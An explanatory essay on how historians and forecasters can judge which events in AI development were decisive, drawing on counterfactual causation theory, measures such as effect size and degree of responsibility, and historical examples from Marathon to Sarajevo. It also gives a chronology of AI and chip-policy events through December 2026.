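# How to identify the decisive moments in AI development

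## What a decisive moment is, and the AI background

Historians of a technology usually single out a few events as decisive, such as an invention, a product launch, a law, or sometimes an accident. People have already proposed many decisive events in the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and they propose more while the events are still under way. Calling an event decisive means claiming that things would have gone differently without it, or that someone could have made them go differently. Both claims are hard to check, as two events from the past decade show.

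In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and six colleagues working at Google described the transformer, a new design for a neural network (a program of many simple connected units that learns from examples). They presented it mainly as an advance in machine translation. Earlier translation networks mostly processed a sentence one position at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. The transformer relates all the positions to one another at once, so many processors can share the work. The larger of the paper's two models set a record for a single model in English-to-French translation after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

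The transformer paper had a modest reception. The programme of the main machine-learning conference, NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Events with Videos*, lists it as a "spotlight", a short talk, rather than one of the few dozen full talks. A different Google paper, about capsules, drew the "crazy, packed poster session" that Synced (2017) reported from the conference, where a presenter answered questions for at least three hours. The technology site TechSpot later wrote that the transformer's inventors had published it "quietly". Specialists did notice, and one referee called the work "already the talk of the community" in the peer reviews posted under NeurIPS's *Attention is All you Need* (2017). Most of the leading general-purpose models now use the transformer design, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts.

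The second event drew public attention immediately. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) said the board removed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The Associated Press had reported the story by the next morning (O'Brien, 2023). Over the following days, 745 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit, and Microsoft offered Altman a job. He returned to OpenAI on 22 November.

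Most people would now say that the transformer mattered more. In 2024 Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip designer Nvidia, gave the paper's authors framed plates that read "You transformed the world", as NVIDIA reported. But the referee who admired the paper also wrote that none of its techniques were "strikingly novel in themselves", and Vaswani and colleagues named three other networks that addressed the same bottleneck. If the eight had never worked together, someone else might have published something similar before long, in which case the paper changed rather little. Or perhaps nobody would have found the right combination for years, and there is no way to test which is true.

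It is also hard to tell whether Altman's removal from OpenAI was decisive. It was reversed after five days, but only one of the four directors who remained after the firing kept a seat on the next board. During those days, the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival company, turned down talks that could have led to a merger with OpenAI. If he had agreed to talks, or if a few hundred fewer employees had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, a different company might be leading AI in 2026.

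### Three questions that people run together

"Which mattered more?" covers three questions, and an event can rank high on one and low on the others.

One question is which events historians will write about. *Historical significance* is the importance that later historians give an event. It depends partly on what the event caused, but also on how dramatic it was, which documents survive and what readers want explained. Historians will probably write about the OpenAI affair regardless of what it changed, because it involved a small cast, a deadline and a reversal.

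Another question is which events changed the outcome. A *pivotal event* is one without which a stated later outcome would probably have been very different. The outcome has to be stated because the same event can be pivotal for one outcome and not for another. The transformer, for example, could be pivotal for the appearance of ChatGPT in 2022 and irrelevant to whether capable chatbots exist in 2040. Judging whether an event was pivotal requires a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if a past event had gone differently. That judgement usually depends on *replaceability*, which is how soon something else would have had the same effect if the event had not occurred.

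*Leverage* is how much an actor can change the expected outcome by acting at a given moment. It belongs to a particular person or organisation at a particular time, and when it goes unused, there is no event for historians to date. Google in the years after 2017 is a plausible case of unused leverage. It had the transformer before anyone else and employed the people who built it. Former Google scientists and engineers told a columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2023) that ideas there needed sign-off from several layers of management. They had left the company and were speaking after OpenAI's success had made Google look slow, so their accounts should be treated with some caution. If they are roughly right, a manager could have changed which company led the field by approving a public chatbot in 2019, but none did.

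The best opportunity to change an outcome can also come before the event everyone remembers. Three directors left OpenAI's board in the months before November 2023, and their departures gave the remaining members the votes to remove Altman. Anyone who wanted to prevent the crisis would have done better to fill those seats than to negotiate on the Sunday after his removal.

Some turning points have outcomes that no one can influence. For example, no one's decision could change whether a neural network keeps improving as engineers make it larger. People could choose only whether to pay for the experiment and how to respond to the result.

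### Who asks, and why

Historians mostly ask about significance and cause, and they can ask after the event. Forecasters need answers earlier, because they want to watch for events that would shift the odds of some later outcome. Funders, governments and AI companies care most about leverage, because they have limited money and attention and want to use both when they will make a difference.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If officials act early, they may adopt measures that fail or do harm, but if they wait for proof, they may leave the public exposed. The European Union chose a date in advance, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, a date given beforehand in BISI's commentary on the report, which has the same title. Companies also plan under uncertainty. In 2025, twelve of them published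 or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable.

More people are publicly claiming that the decisive time has come, but their claims don't all concern the same question. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected statements from AI executives that the "singularity" had arrived, meaning the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development. This claim is about magnitude, so it could be true even if nobody can now alter the result. It also comes from people whose companies raise money on the prospect. Axios added that humans still chose the research goals and checked the results. A month later, in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) described recent cybersecurity incidents as a preview of losing control of AI. In *The AI Tipping Point*,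 a TIME cover story, Perrigo (2026) asked whether companies and governments could agree to act, which is a question about leverage.

### Training, release and chips

An AI *model* is a very long list of numbers called *weights*, each of which sets the strength of a connection between two units in the network. GPT-3, which OpenAI launched in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. *The history of AI* (Mucci, Finio and Downie, 2024) calls the launch a landmark because of the model's size. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

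A *training run* is the computation that produces a model from data. The network makes a guess about an example, an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the weights, and this repeats many times. Google's larger translation model went through 300,000 such steps at about one second each. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and largest stage of training one now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then tune the model for particular uses in shorter stages. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can start a large run, and those that do decide deliberately.

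*Deployment* means putting a finished system to use. A company can deploy a system to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or only to its own staff. Internal deployment makes events harder to date, because a model may start to have effects months before outsiders hear of it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can later change or withdraw it.

Developers lose that option when they release an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download. They cannot recall the weights, and users can remove the safeguards. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model this way on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell by 17 to 18 percent, according to the list *2025 in artificial intelligence*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by around three months on average, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global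 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at under a year. The gap matters for replaceability because if a closed model's abilities will soon be free to download, withholding that model delays access to them by only months.

A *chip export control* restricts the supply of computing power. The United States requires sellers to get a licence before they ship advanced chips to China, and officials can refuse, attach conditions or change their minds. The controls began in October 2022, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In April 2025 President Trump banned sales of Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and in July he eased the ban (Euronews, 2026). Nvidia's later H200 has roughly six times the H20's performance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's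 *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials consider H200 applications case by case. The applicant must show that the sale will not cut into production capacity for American customers, that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures such as customer screening, and that an independent party in the United States has tested the product.

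Export controls have gaps, and other people respond to the controls. Chinese firms that could not legally buy a top chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap with a rule that takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Two days later, Deccan Chronicle carried a Bloomberg story, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The January permission alone is therefore weak evidence of how many chips reached China. The argument continued into December, when Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

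### A short chronology, 2012 to December 2026

虎嗅网's *人工智能八十年进化史* (2026), a Chinese essay on eighty years of AI, argues that any list of dates is a set of guesses about historical significance and makes progress look more sudden than it was. Its example is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that opens most modern accounts. AlexNet's success in 2012 depended on a training method from the 1980s, graphics chips and a large collection of labelled pictures, all of which became good enough at about the same time.

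| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 虎嗅网 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beats the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go | 虎嗅网 |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | Vaswani and colleagues |
| 2020 | OpenAI launches GPT-3 | Mucci and colleagues |
| October 2022 | The United States begins its controls on chip exports to China | Built In |
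| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 虎嗅网 |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman, who returns five days later | OpenAI |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | *2025 in artificial intelligence* |
| 21 January 2025 | President Trump announces Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX | *2025 in artificial intelligence* |
| April and July 2025 | The United States bans sales of the H20 chip to China, then eases the ban | Euronews |
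| July 2025 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI models reach gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| 13 January 2026 | The United States opens H200 sales to China to case-by-case approval | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| July 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | Axios |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act begin | BISI |
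| August 2026 | Demis Hassabis gives up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind; OpenAI briefs US officials on Astra, a more powerful model | Axios |
| By mid-September 2026 | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, drawing wide attention to AI safety | Perrigo |
| 16 November 2026 | The United States requires licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms | Inquisitr |
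| By 18 November 2026 | Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China | Deccan Chronicle |
| 3 December 2026 | Jensen Huang testifies before the Senate Banking Committee | ABC News |

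## How to measure how much an event mattered

The plainest measure of how much an event mattered is its *effect size*, the difference in an outcome's expected value between the world with the event and the world without it:

effect size = E(V with the event) − E(V without the event)

V is whatever outcome someone cares about, expressed as a number. E, the expected value, is the average over the ways things could go, each weighted by its probability. An average is useful even for the world that actually happened, because what followed an event may partly be luck. Suppose a company launches a mediocre product and its main competitor's factory burns down the next day. Someone who compares what followed with an imagined world without the launch, and probably without the fire, will credit the launch with the effects of the fire.

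How much an event mattered also depends on what would have happened instead. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) measures an event's effect against "the salient alternative or status quo", but there is often more than one candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example in which Suzy, who is allergic to coconut, steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill. The theft made her ill if she would otherwise have left the shop with nothing, but it made no difference to her illness if she would otherwise have paid for the cake. Some philosophers conclude that a causal claim is incomplete until it names the alternatives. The alternative to Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI might be no removal, or an agreed departure two months later, and the effect sizes could be very different.

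An event's measured value also depends on how many periods are counted. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a feature of the world that can contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event, the feature exists only in periods 2 and 3. With the event, it exists in all four, so the event is worth 1 + 8 = 9. Counting only the first three periods would give a value of 1. They split the 9 into persistence (the feature lasts 4 periods), contingency (half of that duration is due to the event) and significance (the extra periods are worth 4.5 each on average), so that 4 × 0.5 × 4.5 = 9.

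### When someone else would have done it soon after

In a competitive field, much of what happens would have happened anyway, a little later. If a substitute for an event would have arrived t months later, the *time-shift model* counts only the effect of having the event t months earlier.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a method that immediately raises an industry's output from 10 units a month to 30, and a rival was six months from publishing the same method. The laboratory's publication adds 20 units a month for six months, or 120 units. After that, output is the same as it would have been without it. Someone who forgot the rival would count the extra output for as long as the method stayed in use.

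| Outcome | What happens without the event | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Total output over three months | Rival publishes in month 6 | 60 |
| Total output over ten years | Rival publishes in month 6 | 120 |
| Total output over ten years | Nobody publishes | 2,400 |
| Monthly output at the end of year ten | Rival publishes in month 6 | 0 |

The delay is usually a guess, and an unlikely but long delay can account for most of the estimate. If there was a 90 percent chance that the rival was three months away, and a 10 percent chance that nobody would have found the method within ten years, the expected delay is 14.7 months and the effect size over ten years is 294. The same problem affects estimates for the transformer. Three other designs addressed the same bottleneck, which suggests a short delay, but even a modest chance of a long delay would make up most of the estimate.

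The philosopher Toby Ord gives a general version in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and calls a small shift of the whole curve to an earlier date an "advancement". If the end date stays fixed, the shift removes a slice from the start of the curve and adds one at the end, so the gain is roughly the final value minus the present value, times the length of the shift. The gain doesn't depend on how long the future lasts. In the invented example, it is (30 − 10) × 6 = 120 units. But an advancement may also bring the end forward, for instance if the end comes from a dangerous technology that people now reach sooner. In that case, no slice is added at the end to make up for the one lost at the start. If the industry in the example also closed six months earlier, the new method would leave it 60 units worse off overall.

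Ord thinks many events that seem to have permanently accelerated progress were only advancements, because someone would have brought them about eventually. Farming, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, so it may be an exception.

People have argued about ChatGPT in these terms. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) defended his earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Critics said the work had sped up AI, and he responded partly that other people were increasingly certain to have done it anyway. In the comments, one reader guessed that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment, when total AI investment in 2023 was perhaps $200 to $500 billion. Someone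 replied that this was possible, but estimated that without the release, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) would arrive only one to four weeks later. The first reader answered that the money would go disproportionately into general AI, and that there was some chance the release had made a huge difference to the race between companies. They disagreed partly about the size of the effect, but they were also partly talking about different outcomes.

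The time-shift model assumes that without the event, the same thing would have happened later. It works badly if a different company would have released a different product under different rules. The model also faces a moral objection. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls it a "dangerous argument" to say that advancing AI capabilities matters little if others will soon do the same. If five laboratories are each about to publish the same harmful method, each can correctly calculate that holding back alone would change almost nothing, even though all five holding back would change a great deal. The effects of the individual laboratories therefore don't add up to the effect of the group.

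### Overdetermination and pre-emption

An outcome is *overdetermined* when two or more causes each suffice to produce it, as with the five laboratories. In *pre-emption*, one cause produces the outcome, but a backup would have produced it if the first had not. In both cases, the outcome would still occur if one cause were removed, so that cause's effect size on whether the outcome occurs is zero. For pre-emption, this seems wrong as a measure of causation, because the first cause did produce the outcome. Philosophers have worked on this problem for fifty years.

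In David Lewis's 1973 theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a later event depends on an earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one. Lewis judged this by considering the possible world that lacks the earlier event but is otherwise most like the actual one. In that world, history is the same until just before the event, a small change prevents it, and the laws of nature determine the rest. Where chance is involved, he asked whether the later event would have been much less probable without the earlier one, which is close to the test for a pivotal event.

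Simple dependence can miss the cause of an event when a backup was ready. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. A shoots and kills him, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, does not shoot. A caused the death, but the death does not depend on A, because B would have killed the dictator if A had not. Lewis therefore looked for a chain of dependence. The death depends on A's bullet in flight, because by then B has given up, and the bullet depends on A, so a chain connects A to the death but none connects B to it.

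But chains don't work when a backup is still on its way. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point, because Billy's would have broken the bottle anyway. In 2000 Lewis proposed that something is a cause if altering it would change whether, when or how the outcome happens. If Suzy had thrown a little sooner, the bottle would have broken sooner, whereas a slight change to Billy's throw makes no difference. This theory seems to count too many things as causes. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain changed when the forest burned, so the theory counts it as a cause of the fire. Most people would say the rain caused only the delay, which is all the time-shift model measures.

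The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a different approach in 2001. They described a situation with variables, and with equations for how each variable depends on the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified their definition. An event is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
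- If one changes the event while holding some set of other variables (possibly none) at their actual values, the outcome no longer happens.
- No part of the event would be enough by itself to meet the other conditions. This stops "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire.

In the bottle example, the variables are who throws, whose rock hits and whether the bottle shatters. Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the shattering doesn't depend on it whichever facts we hold fixed. In a case of overdetermination, where lightning and an arsonist's match would each have burned down a forest, the forest survives only if both are removed. Under Halpern's definition the pair is the cause, and each is part of it.

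The answers depend on which variables the modeller includes. Without variables for whose rock hits, Suzy's throw and Billy's look the same in the model. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, though it can be shown to be useful.

Google's researchers were in Suzy's position if a rival team was close behind them in 2017. Their paper was still an actual cause of the chatbots built on it, even if its effect on the chatbots of 2040 is close to zero. A prize committee should care about the actual cause, but a funder choosing what to support should care more about the size of the effect.

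### Degree of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines an event's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If the event is not a cause, the degree is 0.

Their main example is an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five had voted the other way, the count would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, k is 0 and each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1. In a 1001–0 win, each has a degree of 1/501. Suzy gets 1/2, because one change (Billy not throwing) makes the shattering depend on her, and Billy gets 0.

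Suppose, for example, that the board would have given in to the staff letter demanding Altman's return if it had 500 signatures, but not if it had 499. Nobody knows the real threshold, or whether there was one. The letter had 745 signatures, so 245 people would have had to withhold theirs before any one of the others became critical. Each signer's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/246.

These numbers are not shares of the credit, since the eleven voters' sixths add up to nearly 2 and the total in the 6–5 election is 6. The measure also does not account for the size of each change. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a voter with a single vote a degree of 1/2 when another voter controls 1,000 votes and can split them evenly, because that one change makes the smaller voter critical. For AI, this would put a startup on a level with a government whenever the government's decision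 counted as one change.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining blame as the degree of responsibility an actor should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Historians and forecasters rank events differently for the same reason, since historians judge an event after its outcome is known and forecasters judge it before.

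### The uncertainty an event resolves

Let p be the probability that an event will happen, v1 the expected outcome if it does and v0 the expected outcome if it does not. Before the event, the forecast is p × v1 + (1 − p) × v0. If the event happens, the forecast moves by (1 − p)(v1 − v0). If it does not, the forecast moves the other way by p(v1 − v0). Squaring each movement and weighting it by its probability gives the uncertainty that the event resolves:

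p(1 − p)(v1 − v0)²

An almost certain event, with p = 0.99 and a difference of 40, resolves 0.99 × 0.01 × 1,600 = 15.84. An event with even odds and a difference of 10 resolves 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25, so a forecaster should watch it more closely. When the almost certain event happens, the forecast moves by 0.4, because the forecaster already expected it. The even-odds event moves the forecast by 5 whether or not it happens.

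A historian would rank the two events in the opposite order. Once they have happened, their earlier probabilities matter less than how different the world would have been without them, so the event with a difference of 40 ranks above the one with a difference of 10. The European Commission gaining powers to enforce the AI Act is a plausible example of an almost certain event. The date was known in advance, so forecasters learned little on the day, however large the effects of those powers turn out to be.

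The historian's gap and the forecaster's gap are equal only if the event causes the difference. A forecaster can learn a lot from an event that causes very little. For example, if a model unexpectedly passes a hard test, the result may mainly reveal progress its developers had already made. Whether it is worth spending resources to learn such a result early is a separate question. According to the EA Forum's *Value of information*, that depends on how likely the result is to change a decision and how much it would improve the decision.

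Resolved uncertainty, measured as variance, also adds up across independent events in a way that effect sizes do not. A comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gives the arithmetic for AI investment. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each explain a swing of $10 billion up or down, because 100 × 10² = 100². Those swings total $1,000 billion if their direction is ignored, so one product launch can have moved investment by $10 billion even if ninety-nine other events each moved it by as much.

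### Leverage

None of these measures shows what anyone could do about an event. An actor's leverage is the change in p that the actor can bring about, times the gap:

leverage = (change in p) × (v1 − v0)

A campaigner who can raise the probability of the even-odds event from 0.5 to 0.6 has a leverage of 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the same campaigner can lower the almost certain event only from 0.99 to 0.98, their leverage over it is 0.4 in size. But someone with a veto over that event could take it from 0.99 to 0, for a leverage of 39.6. The event might be almost certain because nobody expects that person to use the veto, so they should still consider the event even though a forecaster can reasonably ignore it.

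One factor is often much easier to estimate than the other. When Anthropic's chief executive turned down talks that could have led to a merger with OpenAI, he had almost complete control over whether the talks took place. But nobody knows how much a merger would have changed AI, so his leverage is unknown too.

MacAskill and colleagues have a similar formula for work on a problem, in which the value of extra work is the value of progress times the amount of progress the work produces. They use "leverage" differently, to mean how much easier progress is now than on average over the whole problem. MacAskill has also compared whole periods of history by how much people living in them can affect the future, which he calls "influentialness".

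### Contingency, triggers and underlying causes

An event can have a large effect because the situation around it was delicate. *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), by the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, defines historical contingency as sensitivity to small changes in the starting conditions. An outcome is more necessary if many different starting points lead to it, and more contingent if a slight change would have led elsewhere. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* documents other writers' use of "contingency" to mean chance, unpredictability or free choice. Ben-Menahem's sense does not require chance. For example, a pencil balanced on its point falls according to the laws of mechanics, but a breath of air can determine which way it falls.

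Halpern discusses an example of a stable outcome in which an engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives just as it would have otherwise. How stable an outcome is also depends on how precisely one describes it. For example, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was probably much more fragile than the existence of capable chatbots by 2040.

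Historians often distinguish a *trigger*, which sets off an outcome at a particular moment, from an *underlying cause*, which made the outcome possible or likely. In a forest fire, a dropped match is the trigger and the dryness of the forest is an underlying cause. If the fire needed both, removing either would have prevented it that day, so they have the same effect size over that day. People still tend to name only one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some flowers die because nobody, including the gardener and the Queen, watered them. Most people name only the gardener, whose job it was. Someone who names only the match may likewise be reporting what was unusual, which isn't necessarily what mattered most.

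Looking over a longer period can separate triggers from underlying causes. *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History* (2014) defends imagining alternative histories as a way to weigh causes. If the forest stays dry all summer, another spark will probably start a fire, so the match only brought it forward by a week or so. If the forest had been wet, most of the summer's sparks would have gone out. The board's vote to remove Altman was a trigger, and the three unfilled board seats were an underlying cause. If the seats had stayed empty, a later dispute might have ended the same way. But some triggers have no substitute. If heavy rain was due the next morning and the rest of the summer was wet, the match determined whether the forest burned at all.

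## How historians test a turning point by imagining it otherwise

To judge how much an event mattered, historians have to describe what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. In the early 1900s, the German sociologist Max Weber explained how they could reason about it anyway. His essay "Objective Possibility and Adequate Causation in Historical Explanation" was a reply to the historian Eduard Meyer, who thought it was pointless to ask what might have happened.

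Weber noticed that Meyer had done this in writing about the Battle of Marathon, where the Athenians defeated a Persian army in 490 BC. Meyer thought the battle determined which of two futures Greece would have. If the Persians had won, priests would probably have come to lead Greek culture, because the Persians supported religious authorities among their subject peoples and Greece already had oracles and mystery cults. The Athenian victory allowed the freer, more worldly culture of classical Athens to develop. Weber argued that historians care about Marathon, and not about every other battle of its size, because of this judgement about what a Persian victory would have meant.

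In his account, the historian isolates one part of a situation, changes it in thought, and uses general knowledge of how people behave to judge what would have followed. A different outcome is *objectively possible* if the known facts and that general knowledge support it, not just if the historian can picture it.

Weber's other term, *adequate causation*, is a matter of degree. A cause is adequate if conditions of its kind generally make the outcome more likely, and a chance cause if it led to the outcome only through an unusual coincidence. For example, loading a die makes a six more likely on every throw, whereas the same flick of the wrist may give a six once and a two the next time. Weber applied the distinction to Berlin in March 1848, when two shots near the royal palace set off street fighting. He thought the shots were only a trigger, because social and political conditions would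 have brought revolution without them.

### Why a single case needs an imaginary second one

*Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) gives a statistical reason why historians cannot avoid counterfactuals. To estimate the effects of several causes, a researcher needs more cases than causes. The usual measure, "degrees of freedom", is the number of cases minus the number of causes minus one, so one war and one proposed cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Without an experiment, the researcher can add either real cases, such as other crises that did or did not lead to war, or an imaginary case that lacks the proposed cause.

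A researcher can compare a crisis with other real crises or with an imaginary one, and both methods have risks. Real crises may differ in ways nobody has measured, so the researcher may credit one cause with the effects of another. In an imaginary case, the researcher can stipulate that everything else is the same, but has to argue for the result from general principles and historical detail.

To rank two causes, a historian has to imagine at least two cases. Suppose a historian says that the staff letter did more than Microsoft's job offer to bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI. The historian has to describe one version of that week with the letter but no offer, and another with the offer but no letter, and show that Altman's return would have been more likely in the first.

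The imagined change must also be compatible with the facts that the historian keeps fixed. Fearon calls such a counterfactual *cotenable*, a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera blamed the First World War partly on a "cult of the offensive", a belief among European leaders that whoever struck first would gain a great advantage. Without it, he argued, governments would have mobilised more slowly and the crisis of July 1914 would probably have stayed local. Scott Sagan replied that the great powers needed offensive plans to protect their allies. With purely defensive plans, they could not have made credible threats on an ally's behalf, and that might have caused other wars. If Sagan is right, a historian cannot imagine 1914 without the cult of the offensive and keep everything else the same.

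Even a true counterfactual may not identify a cause worth naming. The philosopher Blaise Pascal suggested that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Mark Antony might not have fallen for her and Western history would have gone differently. By that reasoning, the nose would seem to be a cause of the First World War. One answer in Fearon is to compare how probable the war was with and without the supposed cause. The chance of that particular war two thousand years later was practically zero with a different nose, and also practically zero with the actual one, because so many other histories could still have followed. The nose therefore hardly raised the probability of the war, while the cult of the offensive, if Van Evera is right, raised it a great deal.

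### Six criteria, applied to Sarajevo

In a volume first published in 1996, Tetlock and Belkin (2020) proposed six criteria for separating plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones: clarity, cotenability, minimal rewriting of history, consistency with established theory, consistency with established statistics, and further implications that someone can test. The killing of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, is a good case to try them on.

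Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, imagines that Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife survived their visit to Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. In fact, one conspirator attacked them on the way to the city hall and missed. Later their driver took a wrong turn and stopped in front of another conspirator, Gavrilo Princip, who had been lamenting the failure. Princip shot and killed them both at point-blank range. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it a month later, and within another week most of the great powers were fighting.

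*Clarity* means stating exactly what changes and what would follow. "Without Sarajevo there would have been no First World War" could mean no war among the great powers in August 1914, none before 1920, or none ever. The first claim is much easier to defend. "Without Sarajevo" must be made just as specific, because if the archduke's car merely stays on its planned route, the morning's failed attack has still happened and Austria-Hungary still has a grievance.

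That grievance matters for *cotenability* too, because a historian who changes only the route cannot also assume a quiet July in Vienna. But the archduke had opposed war with Serbia for fear of fighting Russia, so the shooting gave the war party in Vienna its pretext and removed one of its main opponents. Keeping him alive reverses both effects without requiring a different Russian army or German war plan.

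The Sarajevo case does best on the *minimal-rewrite* criterion, which Lebow credits to Weber. To prevent the assassination, a historian need only imagine that one driver stayed on the planned route, or that someone halted the procession after the first attack. Imagining a Europe without nationalism would mean changing much of nineteenth-century history.

The first problem is with *consistency with theory*, because the established theories disagree. Structural accounts explain the war by lasting features of the European system, such as alliances, arms races and rivalries. In "A Streetcar Named Sarajevo", a 2003 reply to Lebow, the political scientist William R. Thompson argued that the rivalries among the powers had become so entangled that another trigger would probably have started the war. The beliefs of Germany's leaders give this view some support. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg,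 believed that a continental war was inevitable and that Germany's chance of winning it shrank every year. According to a theory of preventive war, a government that believes this will take the next good opportunity if it misses one.

Lebow attributes Germany's fear of Russia to Germany's own war plan. Russia mobilised more slowly than France, and Germany intended to defeat France before Russian forces were ready, so every Russian improvement looked like a threat. With a defensive strategy, German generals could have watched their neighbours' preparations more calmly. Russia's rearmament programme was due for completion around 1917, after which Germany would have been less able to rely on a quick victory in the west. If German leaders had then changed their plans, the danger of war might have passed.

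For *consistency with statistics*, the obvious evidence is that earlier disputes over Morocco (1905–06 and 1911), Bosnia (1908–09) and the Balkans (1912–13) all ended without a war among the great powers. This is fairly weak evidence that peace would have lasted, because even if each crisis had a one-in-five chance of causing a general war, four in a row would still pass peacefully 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). At the same rate, Europe would have had a 64 percent chance of getting through two more crises, but only a 33 percent chance of getting through five. The chance of continued peace therefore depends heavily on how long the dangerous period would have lasted. It also depends on whether the crises were independent, and they probably weren't, since each left some governments less willing to back down in the next.

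The last criterion, *testable implications*, requires historians to check the counterfactual against the documents. German leaders' private papers should show them looking for a pretext before 28 June if they were only waiting for one, or a change afterwards if they were reacting to the killing itself. After studying the diaries of Kurt Riezler, an aide to Chancellor Bethmann-Hollweg, many German historians took a position in between. In Lebow's summary, Bethmann-Hollweg did not set out to provoke a European war, but he knew that an Austrian war with Serbia would be hard to contain, and he preferred a war soon to a war later.

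There is therefore a strong case that the assassination was pivotal for the war that began in August 1914. The case that it was pivotal for whether a great-power war broke out at some point in the following decade is much weaker, and the six criteria don't settle it. They do show that the disagreement is mostly about how soon another trigger would have come and how long Germany's fear of Russia would have lasted. Lebow (2009) values counterfactuals in general for exposing assumptions that scholars take for granted.

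### Putting a number on the railroads

Some counterfactuals can be calculated. Lebow describes how the historian Jay Winter estimated the number of British men of each age killed by the First World War. Winter took death rates from pre-war life insurance policies, projected peacetime rates for 1914–18, and subtracted these from the actual rates. Few people object to this counterfactual, because peacetime death rates change slowly and predictably.

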